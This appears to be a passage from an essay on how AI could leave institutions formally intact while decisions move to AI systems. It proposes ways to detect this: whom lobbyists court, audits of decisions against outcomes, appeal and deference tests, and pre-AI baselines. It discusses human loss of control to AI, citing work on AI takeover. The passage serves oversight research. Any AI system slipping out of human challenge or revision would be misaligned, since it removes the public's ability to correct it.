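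Historians still disagree about why the two halves of Europe diverged. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the plague made workers scarce, whereas AI could make them much less necessary. Western peasants gained because lords needed them, which fits Kulveit's view of where ordinary people's power comes from. But eastern lords needed their peasants just as much and tied them to the land. Being needed gives people a chance to bargain, but institutions affect whether they can use it.

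Nagar and Eaves expect AI to produce large differences between countries. One reason is that laws written before AI shape how people respond to it. In a study they cite, American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because only copyright law compelled them to act. Another reason is unequal access to AI. The United States and China have more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are still offline. Nagar and Eaves expect countries to diverge more if AI advances quickly and stays concentrated, and less if it advances slowly and spreads.

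Competition could push the other way. If a country that leaves military decisions to AI wins its wars, its rivals may have to copy it or lose, whatever their constitutions require. The same pressure applies more weakly to companies and the laws that govern them. It hardly applies to a synagogue, which loses nothing if a congregation in another country starts counting robots toward the quorum for prayer. A general forecast is therefore more likely to hold for armies, companies and the ministries that deal with them than for marriage or prayer.

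The pressures AI will put on institutions are easier to predict than the results. AI will probably tempt legislators everywhere to pass bills they haven't read. Whether they give in will depend on how many staff they have, how closely journalists watch them and whether the opposition gains anything by finding a mistake. A general prediction that parliaments will become ceremonial ignores how much these conditions differ between countries such as Norway and the United Arab Emirates.

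### Signs that the work has moved

We should be able to tell when an institution has kept its form but lost its function by looking at whom people try to influence. In the 1720s and 1730s Robert Walpole had to manage the palace as well as Parliament, because he could have lost his post through a court intrigue. Lobbyists today spend little time on the King. If they also lose interest in members of parliament and start courting the engineers who maintain a ministry's AI system, decisions probably come from that system. Bribes are similar evidence. The corruption investigation around Albania's AI minister concerns officials at the agency that runs the software.

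Auditors could also compare what an institution decides with what happens next. In the valley where nobody reads the ledger, the flow of water would soon stop matching the farmers' vote. A legislature could check how often an agency began applying a new rule before members voted on it, or kept applying one they had rejected. A few such cases may be ordinary disobedience. If they become routine and nobody complains, the vote no longer has any effect.

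An institution's absence can also show whether it still has power, though the evidence is easy to misread. Belgium went 541 days without a new elected government in 2010 and 2011, and its trains still ran because caretaker ministers and regional governments carried on. The country still needed an elected government, since difficult decisions were waiting. A more worrying sign would be a court that closed for three months and reopened with no backlog because companies' AI systems had settled every dispute on terms the companies chose.

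Approval rates alone can't show whether an institution has kept control, because an assembly that passes every bill its AI system proposes may still be doing its job. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines human influence partly as the practical ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A low number of successful appeals could mean that people lack this ability or that the decisions are good. Better tests are whether the system changed after someone won an appeal, and how long the institution would need to replace the system or do the work by hand. If that would take ten years, the right to switch the system off would be of little use in an emergency.

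Accepting a machine's advice is not in itself a bad sign. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use chatbots, treats deference as harmful when it distorts someone's view of reality or leads to judgments that are not really their own. A judge who follows an AI system's recommendation and can explain why it is right hasn't given up her role. An official could interview a sample of judges about their recent rulings, without the software present, and count how many can explain why the recommendations they followed were right.

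Many of these measures need a record from before institutions adopted AI. A drop in the number of amendments to bills means little unless somebody counted them when people still wrote the bills. Parliaments already publish much of this, but few courts or professional bodies record how long a person spends on each decision or how often they overrule a recommendation. They could start doing so while most of their members still remember doing the work without AI.
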